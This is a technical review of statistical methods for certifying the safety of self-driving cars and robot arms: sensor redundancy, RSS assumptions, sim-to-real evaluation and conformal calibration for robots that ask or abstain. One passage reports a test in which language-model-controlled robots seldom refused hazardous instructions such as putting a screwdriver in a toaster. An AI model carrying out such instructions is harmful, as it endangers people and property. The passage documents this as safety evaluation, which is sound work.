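Making each channel ten times more reliable cuts independent joint failures a hundredfold but common-cause joint failures only tenfold. The 10⁻⁸ figure is conservative because it counts two misses in the same hour as simultaneous. Counting only misses in the same minute gives an independent rate of 1.7×10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A shared cause produces both misses at the same moment, so a shorter interval does not reduce its contribution.

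If two subsystems share 1% of their failures, c in Mobileye's formula is about 100 at p = 10⁻⁴, and it grows as p falls. If every pair of the three subsystems shares 1% of its failures, meeting the 10⁻⁹ target takes about 180 million failure-free hours per subsystem. Redundancy then reduces the data requirement by a factor of 17 instead of 13,000.

Showing by testing that shared causes are rare enough takes as much data as testing the combined failure rate directly. For the two channels, keeping the shared contribution below 10⁻⁸ means that at most one failure in 10,000 may have a common cause. To establish this at 95% confidence, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this takes 300 million hours, the same as establishing the 10⁻⁸ directly. The saving in data therefore has to come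 from knowledge of how the sensors work.

Developers can also provoke failures instead of waiting for them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Such tests can show which faults affect several sensors, but how often sensors fail together also depends on how often those faults occur on the road.

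### Evidence on correlated errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the physics of the sensors to argue that their errors are approximately independent. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects while lidar detects reflections from droplets, so their errors differ and do not outvote a correct third sensor. This is a good argument about fog, but every other shared cause of error needs its own argument. Heat may be one such cause, since Possenti and colleagues cite research on temperature-induced calibration drift in both lidar and radar.

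Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between neural networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. They varied the training data, the architecture and the initial weights, yet even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. For rare errors, this means that when one network fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time. If each channel failed at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, two channels with this correlation would still fail together at 6×10⁻⁵ per hour.

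Training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse. Giving the networks different two-dimensional views of the same three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to obtain the full saving in test data. The 0.60 figure should not be used as an estimate for a real car, because a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, and the networks' errors were not selected for being dangerous in traffic. The experiments do show that developing two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

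### Mobileye's present argument

Mobileye now uses two main channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains that each channel builds its own model of the surroundings, which RSS then checks. The company has also built two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. These vehicles are evidence that each channel can drive without the other, but the two channels may still fail at the same time.

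On its current safety page, Mobileye still calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the channels' probabilities of missing it. It argues that separating the sensor types increases independence, and that each channel also detects important objects by more than one method, such as pattern recognition and triangulation between cameras. The page gives no measured rate of simultaneous misses, so the product is best read as a design goal.

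Mobileye has also added other defences. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, Shashua distinguished in 2025 between reproducible errors, which engineers can recreate on a test track, and rare, unpredictable ones. Redundancy is meant to deal with the unpredictable errors. Engineers are to find and eliminate reproducible errors that pose an unreasonable risk, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. This should remove many shared causes of failure, but not those too rare or strange for anyone to have tested.

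The company's stated target is also less demanding than in 2017. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a failure rate no worse than that of human drivers and the elimination of unreasonable risk. Failures with a common cause matter less under this target. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts the rate for human drivers at one injury crash per 50,000 hours. Even if the two channels in the example shared 1% of their failures, they would miss a danger together only once in a million hours. A defect in software used by many cars would still be a fleet-wide risk.

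### IEEE 2846 and the choice of parameters

The idea of explicit assumptions about other road users has spread beyond Mobileye. In 2022 IEEE, an engineering association, issued standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how hard another car might brake. According to IEEE's June 2022 status report, Jack Weast of Intel, whom the RSS paper thanks for help with its text, had chaired the working group before Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair. IEEE's recommended practice 3321 (2024) adds guidance on choosing and validating values for the assumptions. The working group warns that following this guidance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

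The values determine what the proof covers and how much traffic a road can carry. The table changes one value at a time in the 40-metre example and assumes a single lane of five-metre cars, all keeping exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
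| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 59 m | 1,130 |
| Rear car can brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| Response takes 1 s | 57 m | 1,170 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. An optimistic value can cause a crash. If the rear car keeps the 40-metre gap but can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the stopped car at 38 km/h.

A rule-based check can have a similar drawback. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a check unrelated to RSS that replaces a learned planner's trajectory when the trajectory breaks certain rules. In simulation, the check reduced collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

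Hidden road users make the choice harder. At a blind junction, a car could never pull out if it had to allow for another car approaching at any speed, so RSS lets it assume a maximum speed. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not run into the road. On its safety page, Mobileye defends such assumptions with the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a car driving slowly enough to stop for any child on a fast electric bike would block traffic. Human drivers accept some risk there too. But a collision with that child would not count as the car's fault, so RSS does not estimate how often it would happen.

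*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) derives driving limits from the frequency of such events and from maximum acceptable rates of accidents, injuries and deaths. It applies the method in simulation to a pedestrian crossing illegally and to a rear-end collision with a following vehicle. The resulting limits address the total risk, including collisions that other people cause. However, a developer has to estimate how often pedestrians step out, and the worst-case rules of RSS were designed to avoid such estimates.

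## Certifying robot arms from few real trials and many simulated ones

No formula like the RSS following distance exists for grasping an unfamiliar cup, so developers judge a manipulation policy, the learned model that turns camera images into arm movements, by trying it out. Each real trial takes time because someone usually has to put the objects back and record the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* gives 20 to 40 trials as typical. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran 20 trials per task with recent language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, controlling a real two-armed robot.

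Twenty trials are enough when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Leet and colleagues told six models to put a screwdriver into a toaster, a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank into water. No model refused any of these instructions more than once in 20 trials. One refusal in 20 gives an upper bound of 21.6% at 95% confidence, so the models refuse well under half the time. Intermediate rates are much harder to measure. A policy that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials has a 95% interval of 56% to 94%, and another that succeeds in 12 has one of 36% to 81%, so the test can't show which is better.

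Simulated trials are almost free, but their results are wrong by an unknown amount. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives guarantees from simulated runs alone. Its bounds cover the average cost of a run, the costs of the worst runs and the probability of failure, for a robot of any complexity. The basic version assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly. A user can widen the bounds to tolerate a mismatch, but has to specify how large it may be. The paper also shows that a developer who certifies the best of several policies must correct for that selection, because the policy may have scored best by luck. All the experiments used the MuJoCo simulator.

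### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures the mismatch between simulation and reality instead of assuming it. The tester draws many setups at random, each an object in a starting position, and builds a digital copy of each. The policy runs in every copy, and also on the real robot in a few randomly chosen setups. Each real run is paired with the simulated run of the same setup, and the average difference between paired results estimates the simulator's bias.

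Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of a very large number of simulated runs. In the paired runs, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% of the time in reality. The corrected estimate is

90% + (80% − 88%) = 82%

This is higher than the 80% observed on the real robot because the paired setups were slightly harder than average, as the simulated success rates of 88% and 90% suggest. The calculation uses prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for data with a few reliable labels and many machine predictions, such as a collection of galaxy images that people have only partly classified.

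### Why individual outcomes matter

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, but it has statistical error because it is estimated from a small number of paired real and simulated runs. This error is smaller when the simulated runs fail in the same setups as the real ones.

With 50 pairs, the rates in the example give 10 real failures and 6 simulated ones. The table shows how the estimate's precision depends on how many of those 6 occur in the same pair as a real failure. The figures are for unlimited extra simulation, so the only remaining error is in the correction.

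| Simulated failures that match real ones | Variance of the difference | Typical error of the estimate | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0.074 | 3.8 points | 109 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.154 | 5.5 points | 52 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.194 | 6.2 points | 41 |
| 0 of 6 | 0.314 | 7.9 points | 26 |
| No simulator used | 0.160 (real results) | 5.7 points | 50 |

In the first four rows, the corrected estimate is 82% and the simulator's average is off by the same amount, but the simulator's effect on the value of the real trials ranges from more than doubling it to halving it. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount would be ideal for this method. Even if its average is right, a simulator is useless when it fails on different objects than the real robot does.

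SureSim therefore tries to make each real run and its paired simulation agree. It uses the same random seed for both, because some policies choose their movements partly at random. For each real starting position, it also runs the simulation from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square and averages the scores. This reduces the effect of grasps that barely succeed or barely fail, and requires no extra real trials.

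### Tests on a real arm

The experiments used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A commercial tool generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The additional simulations used more than 2,100 digital objects from an existing collection.

They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting sequence. It had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations and was tested on doing the same with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose vision-language-action model, which they had trained further on seven objects. Runs could earn partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object but failing to place it. All results use 60 pairs and 90% confidence.

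| Test | Average real score | Average simulated score in the pairs | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 24.6% | 18.8% | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 82.5% | 82.0% | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 98.3% | 93.2% | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

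For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. It would take roughly 80 real-only trials to get an interval as narrow as the 60 pairs gave. Based on the variances alone, the number would be about 115, but an interval that is valid for small samples also has to allow for extreme results, and a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1. Each of the 60 "trials" was an average over five starting positions, so the robot made 300 attempts.

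The last row excludes the hardest starting position. Without it, π0 almost always succeeded, and its rare failures were unrelated to those in the simulator. SureSim did no better than real trials alone. This is a bad sign for safety work, because the robots worth certifying almost never fail.

A simulator that matched reality more closely would help. A further test used one version of the simulator in place of reality and a second version, with different lighting, as the simulator. The correlation between the two was 0.97, and taking differences cut the variance from 0.116 to 0.006. None of the simulators came close to this in the tests with real robots.

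The proof also requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers removed objects of a very different kind or shape but acknowledge that the match is approximate, since no large collection of real objects with digital copies exists. In the test with four starting positions, π0 scored 82.0% on the digital copies of the real objects and 77.2% on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is about 78%, although the policy averaged 82.5% on the real objects. The 120 real objects may have been easy by chance, or the digital collection may be harder. In the second case, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and more simulation won't correct it. In the terms of He and colleagues, a mismatch between the two sets of objects is an environment-model error, and the pairs measure only the system-model error.

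### Testing by betting

Pairing is often impractical because it requires a digital copy of each real setup, and for some tests nobody can make a reliable one. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing any runs. Its method builds on testing claims by betting against them, which SureSim also does to calculate its intervals.

Suppose someone claims that a robot fails 20% of the time, and a tester suspects that it fails less often. The tester starts with one dollar and bets on success before each trial, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. With one possible stake, the money grows by 20% after each success and shrinks by 80% after each failure. If the robot really fails 20% of the time, gains and losses balance on average:

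0.8 × 20% − 0.2 × 80% = 0

By Ville's inequality, the tester then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A tester who reaches 20 dollars can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. With this stake, the tester gets there after 17 successes in a row, or after 26 successes if there is one failure along the way.

The tester uses the same trials to place similar bets against every other possible failure rate. The rates that these bets do not rule out form the confidence interval, which Chen and Weng call a certificate. Because Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of bets, the tester can check the result after every trial and stop at any time, which the zero-failure formula does not allow.

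Any stake chosen before the trial gives a valid test, but a badly chosen one makes little money, so false claims take more trials to reject and the interval stays wide. The best stake depends on the robot's true average and variance. Existing methods estimate these from the trials so far, so their early bets are poor.

Chen and Weng take the estimates from several simulators, each of which predicts an average and a variance. Before each real trial, the algorithm combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real results well, and uses the combined prediction to set the stake. Only real results change the money, so a poor simulator can lead to bad bets and a wide interval but can't make the guarantee false. This is a clear advantage over the Stanford bounds, which fail if the simulator differs from reality by more than the user allowed for.

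### How much the bets gain

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and three robots. A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands while cameras measured its tracking error. For the other two robots, they replayed recorded results. In one set of recordings, a wheeled robot with an arm had to line up a laser sensor with small reflective targets, as a substitute for inserting a peg into a hole. In the other, a swinging steel ball struck a four-legged robot.

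The new intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. The reduction was 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most 10. These averages don't give the margin over the best competitor, because the nine methods include classic general-purpose bounds as well as recent ones. They also leave out SureSim, which needs paired real and simulated trials and was tested only on the humanoid. Chen and Weng report that the new intervals were narrower than SureSim's in that test.

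Simulators play a smaller role than the paper's title suggests. No simulator of the robot was available for the two replayed tests, so the bank consisted of artificial probability distributions, in some cases hundreds of them. These are a wide range of guesses that contain no information about the robot, and the algorithm learns which to trust. Only the humanoid test used physical simulation, with three versions of a MuJoCo model. The three simulators did about as well overall as much larger artificial banks and narrowed the interval faster in the early trials. The experiments are good evidence for the betting strategy, but only the humanoid test shows what a simulator adds.

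The method also has a limit that no simulator can remove. Suppose the tester bets against a failure rate of p. At fair odds, a success can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − p), because a larger stake could leave the tester in debt. After n successes and no failures the tester has at most 1/(1 − p)ⁿ dollars, which reaches 20 only when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The zero-failure formula applies here too, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% still takes at least 299 real trials, even if the simulators are perfect. SureSim has a similar limit, because a few agreeing pairs can't rule out a rare disagreement between the simulator and reality. For measuring ordinary success rates, pairing is worthwhile when digital copies are accurate, and betting with a bank is safer when nobody knows how good the simulators are.

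### Comparing models one step at a time

SureSim and the betting method use only the score of each run. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead compares the predictions of a simple mathematical model of a robot with those of a detailed simulator with random disturbances at each time step. For every state and command, a simulation-gap function gives an upper limit on the difference between the model's predicted next state and the simulator's average next state. An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model that tolerates errors of that size.

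To find the function, the researchers sample states densely, run the simulator many times for each state and command, and average the results. They then fit a function that lies above all the measured differences. To cover the states between the samples, they assume that the model and the simulator are smooth, meaning that a small change in the current state changes the next state by at most a known multiple of that change. They also assume a limit on the simulator's random variation. In practice they estimate the multiple and the limit from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates.

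One test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the group's earlier method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper's guarantee has a stated probability of 95.95%, but it concerns the average path, which can avoid an obstacle that individual runs hit. The 1,000 collision-free runs are stronger evidence for the starting point tested, since they give an upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate in the simulator at 95% confidence.

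The 95.95% figure is also doubtful. The proof bounds the averaging error for one state and command at a time, but the controller relies on the bound holding for all of them at once. The chance that at least one of many averages is too far off can be much higher than the chance for any single average.

Extending the method to a robot arm would be difficult. The TurtleBot has three state variables, so halving the distance between samples requires eight times as many. An arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, because each joint has a position and a speed, and halving the distance would require 16,384 times as many samples. Smoothness is also a poor assumption for grasping, because forces change abruptly when a finger touches an object.

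Despite the paper's title, its guarantee covers only the simulator. It applies to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap between the simulator and real machines to future work.

### Testing a new policy on old recordings

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that doesn't require a bound on the gap between simulation and reality. It is for a robot that already works safely under an existing policy and is due to receive a new one trained in simulation. Before the new policy controls the robot, Dejavu uses recordings of the old policy to estimate the new policy's cost, which could be the number of broken glasses or the time spent above a speed limit.

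The estimate uses importance weights. Suppose the old policy grasps quickly in 10% of cases, breaking 3% of those glasses, and slowly in the rest, breaking 1%. It breaks 1.2% of glasses overall. If the new policy would grasp quickly in 20% of cases, each recorded fast grasp counts twice and each slow one counts 0.89 times. The weighted breakage rate is 1.4%, which is the expected rate for the new policy. The recordings come from the real robot, so simulator errors don't affect the result. A poor simulator only makes the new policy more likely to fail the test or to need more recordings to pass.

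Dejavu then uses betting to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's average cost, and deploys the policy only if the bound is below a set limit. Each test may use a share of a fixed lifetime allowance for error. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never total more than one. If the allowance is 7.5%, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy through a mistaken test stays below 7.5%, however many updates follow. A separate allowance covers the chance that the original policy was unsafe. This method addresses the need for a new proof after every software update, a problem for which He and colleagues knew of no effective practical solution.

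Besides a score, the recordings must contain the states the robot was in, the actions it took and the probability with which the old policy chose each action. An old policy that always grasps slowly provides no evidence about fast grasps. As in simulated traffic, multiplying the weights over many steps can make them very large, so Dejavu caps them and assumes that the cap never takes effect. If the cap does take effect, the estimated cost may be too low, which could make an unsafe policy look safe. Keeping the new policy close to the old one makes this less likely but also limits how much each update can improve the robot.

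In three benchmark tasks, Dejavu kept the cost within its limit and outperformed the other methods that did so. The "real" environment in these tests was another simulation, and two of the tasks allowed up to ten million recorded steps. At 20 milliseconds per step, a physical robot would need about 56 hours to collect that many. Tangri and Calliess say the main limitation is the amount of data. They also assume that the robot's surroundings behave the same way throughout and that each run starts afresh, whereas a household robot would have to work among the results of its earlier mistakes.

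### From percentages to rare failures

SureSim's 16-point interval can help decide whether to develop a policy further, but it is far too wide to show that a robot is safe around people. Even the threshold for robots that handle goods is one failure in 10,000 items, and the figures for cars and aircraft are lower.

More simulation would not close this gap. Suppose a policy never fails in a million simulated runs, and 60 paired runs also produce no real or simulated failures. Every difference is zero, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is zero. But a robot that fails in 4.9% of real runs, always for a reason missing from the simulator, would still have a 5% chance of passing all 60. Lowering the 4.9% to one in 10,000, with the same 5% chance of passing, takes 29,956 pairs without a failure, which is as many real trials as a test with no simulator. To need fewer, the developer must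 have some other reason to believe that the simulator includes the important causes of failure.

These methods also certify only what the score measures, under the conditions of the test. In the SureSim experiments, the score measured how well an arm at one table moved toy food. An average doesn't show which objects cause the failures, so it does little to help a robot decide when to stop and ask.

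## Robots that stop or ask when unsure

If someone tells a household robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one, a wrong guess could start a fire. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed that the robot should ask which one the person means. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model list several possible next actions and give each a probability. The software discards the implausible ones. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

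Deciding which options are implausible is hard because neural networks are often overconfident, so a probability cutoff of, say, 20% is unreliable by itself. KnowNo sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the right answer at a chosen rate. The rate holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a robot with a poor model will have to ask more often.

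### From calibration cases to a threshold

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold with data that played no part in training the model. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, give the general recipe. The developer collects n calibration cases, each with a known right action, and gives each a score that is high when the model did badly. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. To tolerate an error rate of α, the developer takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where

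k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

In a new situation, the software scores every possible action in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.

With 100 cases and a 10% error target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, both remain and the robot asks. If the owner answers "the plastic bowl" and the model then gives it 95%, the robot goes ahead.

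If the new case is exchangeable with the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the scores are ranked together. The software drops the right action only if that score is in one of the top ten places, so it keeps the right action with probability 91/101, or 90.1%.

This is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a developer who calibrates once before shipping the robot relies on a single set. Coverage (the share of new cases in which the right action remains) varies between sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters 91 and 10, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and one in eighteen gives less than 85%.

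*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in a robot that searches unfamiliar rooms for an object. It uses a stricter rank, chosen so that coverage meets its target with 99% confidence. For 100 cases and a 10% error target, the formula selects the 97th smallest score instead of the 91st. This gives a PAC bound, with separate figures for risk and confidence.

Lower error targets require many more calibration cases, because the rank k can't exceed the number of scores. A 10% target requires at least 9 cases, a 1% target 99, and a 0.01% target 9,999. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite, so no action is ruled out and the robot always asks.

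### What asking costs

The 90% guarantee covers all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. If people always answer correctly, the robot does the wrong thing in at most 10% of cases on average. But if it asks in half of all cases, all of its errors occur in the other half, so it may be wrong up to 20% of the time when it acts alone.

Feliren and colleagues measured how much help a robot needs to succeed more often. They simulated a robot that used a navigation model called DUET to follow written directions through a building. When more than a chosen number of candidate moves remained, the robot asked for help and the simulator supplied the correct move.

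| The robot asks when the set holds | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The simulated helper knew the destination and the whole map, and it never made a mistake. A person answering from another room would do worse, and might stop paying attention if the robot asked for help at two out of every three steps.

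### Refusals by vision-language-action models

KnowNo prunes a short list of actions described in words. Vision-language-action models produce continuous movements, so they usually have no list to prune. Developers instead calibrate a score, such as predicted risk, for each movement or run.

Some systems draw several candidate movements from a model and execute the one that a second model rates highest, even if all of them are bad. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, May 2026) adds the option of executing none. A small network uses the camera images, the state of the robot's joints and the proposed movement to predict the risk that the movement will exceed a force limit. Calibration sets the highest predicted risk at which the robot may proceed.

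Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm picking up groceries. When the robot could not abstain, 8.6% of its movements exceeded the force limit. With a target of 5%, it executed 80% of its chosen movements, of which 3.1% exceeded the limit, and task success rose slightly, from 68% to 71%. A threshold tuned on held-out data without conformal calibration did almost as well in the typical case, at 3.4%. But when they repeated the experiment with different splits of the data, its rate ranged up to 14.3%, compared with 6.1% for the calibrated threshold.

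The experiment also tested two signs of uncertainty that are easier to compute: the policy's own confidence and the disagreement between candidates. Neither had any useful correlation with unsafe force. Both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise that the software had added to produce the candidates, so they measured that noise rather than the policy's uncertainty. They became somewhat informative when the candidates differed because of the policy's own randomness.

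Singh and colleagues state in their theorem that at most 5% of executed movements are unsafe, but their calibration rule ensures only that at most 5% of all decisions, including those in which the robot abstains, lead to an unsafe movement. The limit among executed movements is therefore 6.25% (5% / 0.8) if the robot executes 80% of its choices, and 25% if it executes 20%. In the main experiment, the observed rate among executed movements was below 5% in 86% of the data splits. Singh and colleagues did not use a physical robot.

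*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) also chooses among candidate movements. It calculates a calibrated upper limit on how far each candidate departs from a demonstrator's movement and executes the one with the lowest limit, which raised success in simulation from 56% to 73%. The gain came entirely from the learned part of the score, because calibration adds the same constant to every candidate's score and so can't change which one is chosen.

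A vision-language-action model may fail with one wording of an instruction and succeed with another. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (June 2026), Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy trained a second model to reword the instruction as the task proceeds. Rewording sometimes lowered the success rate in unfamiliar scenes, so they also trained a predictor to estimate from the first camera image whether it would help. The system rewords only if the predictor's score passes a threshold. They calibrated this threshold on altered scenes where rewording reduced success, so that the system would reword in at most 10% of such scenes.

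In simulation, calibration reduced these wrongful approvals from 38.9% to 9.3% of the harmful cases. On a real Franka arm, they fell from 55 of 90 episodes (61.1%) to 2 (2.2%). Each combination of task and scene had 30 trials, so the 90 episodes cover only about three combinations, and the hardware evidence is weaker than the episode count suggests. Overall success in simulation was 70.9% when the software always reworded, 75.0% with an uncalibrated refusal rule and 76.0% with the calibrated one, so most of the improvement came from allowing the software to refuse at all.

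### Alarms during a run

Other systems monitor a run in progress and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares a failure score at every moment with a threshold that varies over the course of the task. It derives the threshold from successful runs, following an earlier detector called SAFE. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which covers six real-world tasks, uses a constant threshold because some tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary too much in length. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, so false alarms from the two can add up.

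A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits false alarms. If the target is 10%, at most about 10% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, but the detector could still miss every failure. To limit missed failures, a developer has to calibrate on failed runs, which are harder to collect and may cause damage.

Failure detectors also have to work in new surroundings. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether deliberately altering scenes in the training and calibration data makes alarms more robust. Identifying the kind of failure is harder than detecting one. On a real robot, the detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) identified the right kind in 54% to 57% of cases on tasks it had seen, and in 13% to 22% on new tasks, where guessing would give 20%. The kind of failure matters because a dropped object and a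 jammed gripper call for different responses.

### A shield against spilling

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, October 2025) used failures for calibration. A Franka arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Before each movement, a world model (a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop) estimated the probability of a spill. If the estimate was too high, a shield blocked the movement and the arm held still.

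One version of the world model used only a wrist camera, which could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Without calibration, the camera-only version greatly underestimated the risk of spills. In over half of the cases where a movement caused a spill, it had predicted a probability below 20%. The version with touch did so once in 50 trials.

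Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills for calibration and aimed to let through at most 12% of movements that would cause a spill. For this target, the conformal formula sets the cutoff at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted spill probabilities. The cutoff was 24% for the version with touch but only 2% for the camera-only version, which had predicted very low probabilities for several real spills.

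| Bottle | Sensors | Shield let the arm pour | Shield intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Camera | 14% | 86% |
| Full | Camera and touch | 14% | 86% |
| Empty | Camera | 18% | 82% |
| Empty | Camera and touch | 60% | 40% |

Each row is based on 50 trials, so the 14% spill rate represents seven spills, which is compatible with the 12% target. Calibration made the camera-only shield about as safe as the other shield, but only by blocking nearly everything, because it still couldn't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. A conformal threshold can compensate for missing information only by making the robot more cautious.

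A second experiment, without conformal calibration, tested a hazard that an ordinary camera did not clearly show. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with an ordinary one. Kim and colleagues then trained another version that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. This version lifted the pan every time, though at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary, so it had learned how to respond to the heat without learning to tell how hot the wax was.

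### Rare situations

A conformal guarantee, like any that averages over the operating distribution, can hold even if the robot is always wrong in certain rare situations. For example, one request in a thousand might involve a choice that could put metal in the microwave. If the model always confidently chose the metal bowl, average coverage would fall by a tenth of a percentage point.

The grocery tasks of Singh and colleagues show a milder version of this. With one threshold for all ten tasks, the rate of unsafe force when handling ketchup met the 5% target in only 71% of data splits. When they calibrated each task separately, every task met the target in at least 93% of splits. Separate calibration requires at least 19 calibration cases per task and works only for categories the developer has thought to separate. When they trained the risk predictor without ketchup data, 9.4% of the executed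 ketchup movements exceeded the force limit.

### Dependent steps

The ranking argument also fails when a developer treats the steps of one run as separate cases. A robot that takes a wrong turn sees the wrong corridor next, so its errors tend to cluster. Feliren and colleagues first calibrated on individual steps pooled from many routes, then tested the result in new buildings. DUET's prediction sets contained the right move at 85.4% of steps when the target was 90%, and at 60.8% when the target was 70%. Even if coverage were truly 90% at each step and errors were independent, the sets would contain the right move at every step of a ten-step route only 35% of the time.

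The developer can calibrate on whole episodes instead of individual steps, taking the worst score from each of 100 calibration routes and setting the threshold at the 91st smallest. If the worst score on a new route is below this threshold, all the others are too, so the 90% guarantee covers the whole route. KnowNo did the same for plans of fixed length, and *ENCP* extends the method to routes of any length. *ENCP* requires the routes to be exchangeable, but steps within a route can depend on each other in any way.

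This protection makes the sets larger, because one difficult step determines the score of an entire route. At the 90% target, DUET's average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7. Whole-route coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of its target when calibration and test routes came from the same pool, but it fell short in five of six combinations of model and data set when the test routes were in new buildings.

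Chen and colleagues' study has a similar gap between calibration and use, because they calibrated in a simulator configured to match a small wheeled robot and then ran 24 searches on the robot itself. The error target for these searches was 45%, so even a valid guarantee would ensure only that a known successful path stayed available 55% of the time.

### The robot's effect on its own data

When a robot stops or asks for help, it changes the situations it meets next, so they differ from those used for calibration. This is called feedback-induced distribution shift. Feliren and colleagues calibrated on unassisted routes, but a robot that receives help reaches places it would not have reached alone. They therefore don't claim that the coverage guarantee holds for assisted routes, including those used to measure the 98.8% success rate. People's reactions to a robot can cause the same kind of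 shift. For example, pedestrians may wait at the kerb when a car drives faster.

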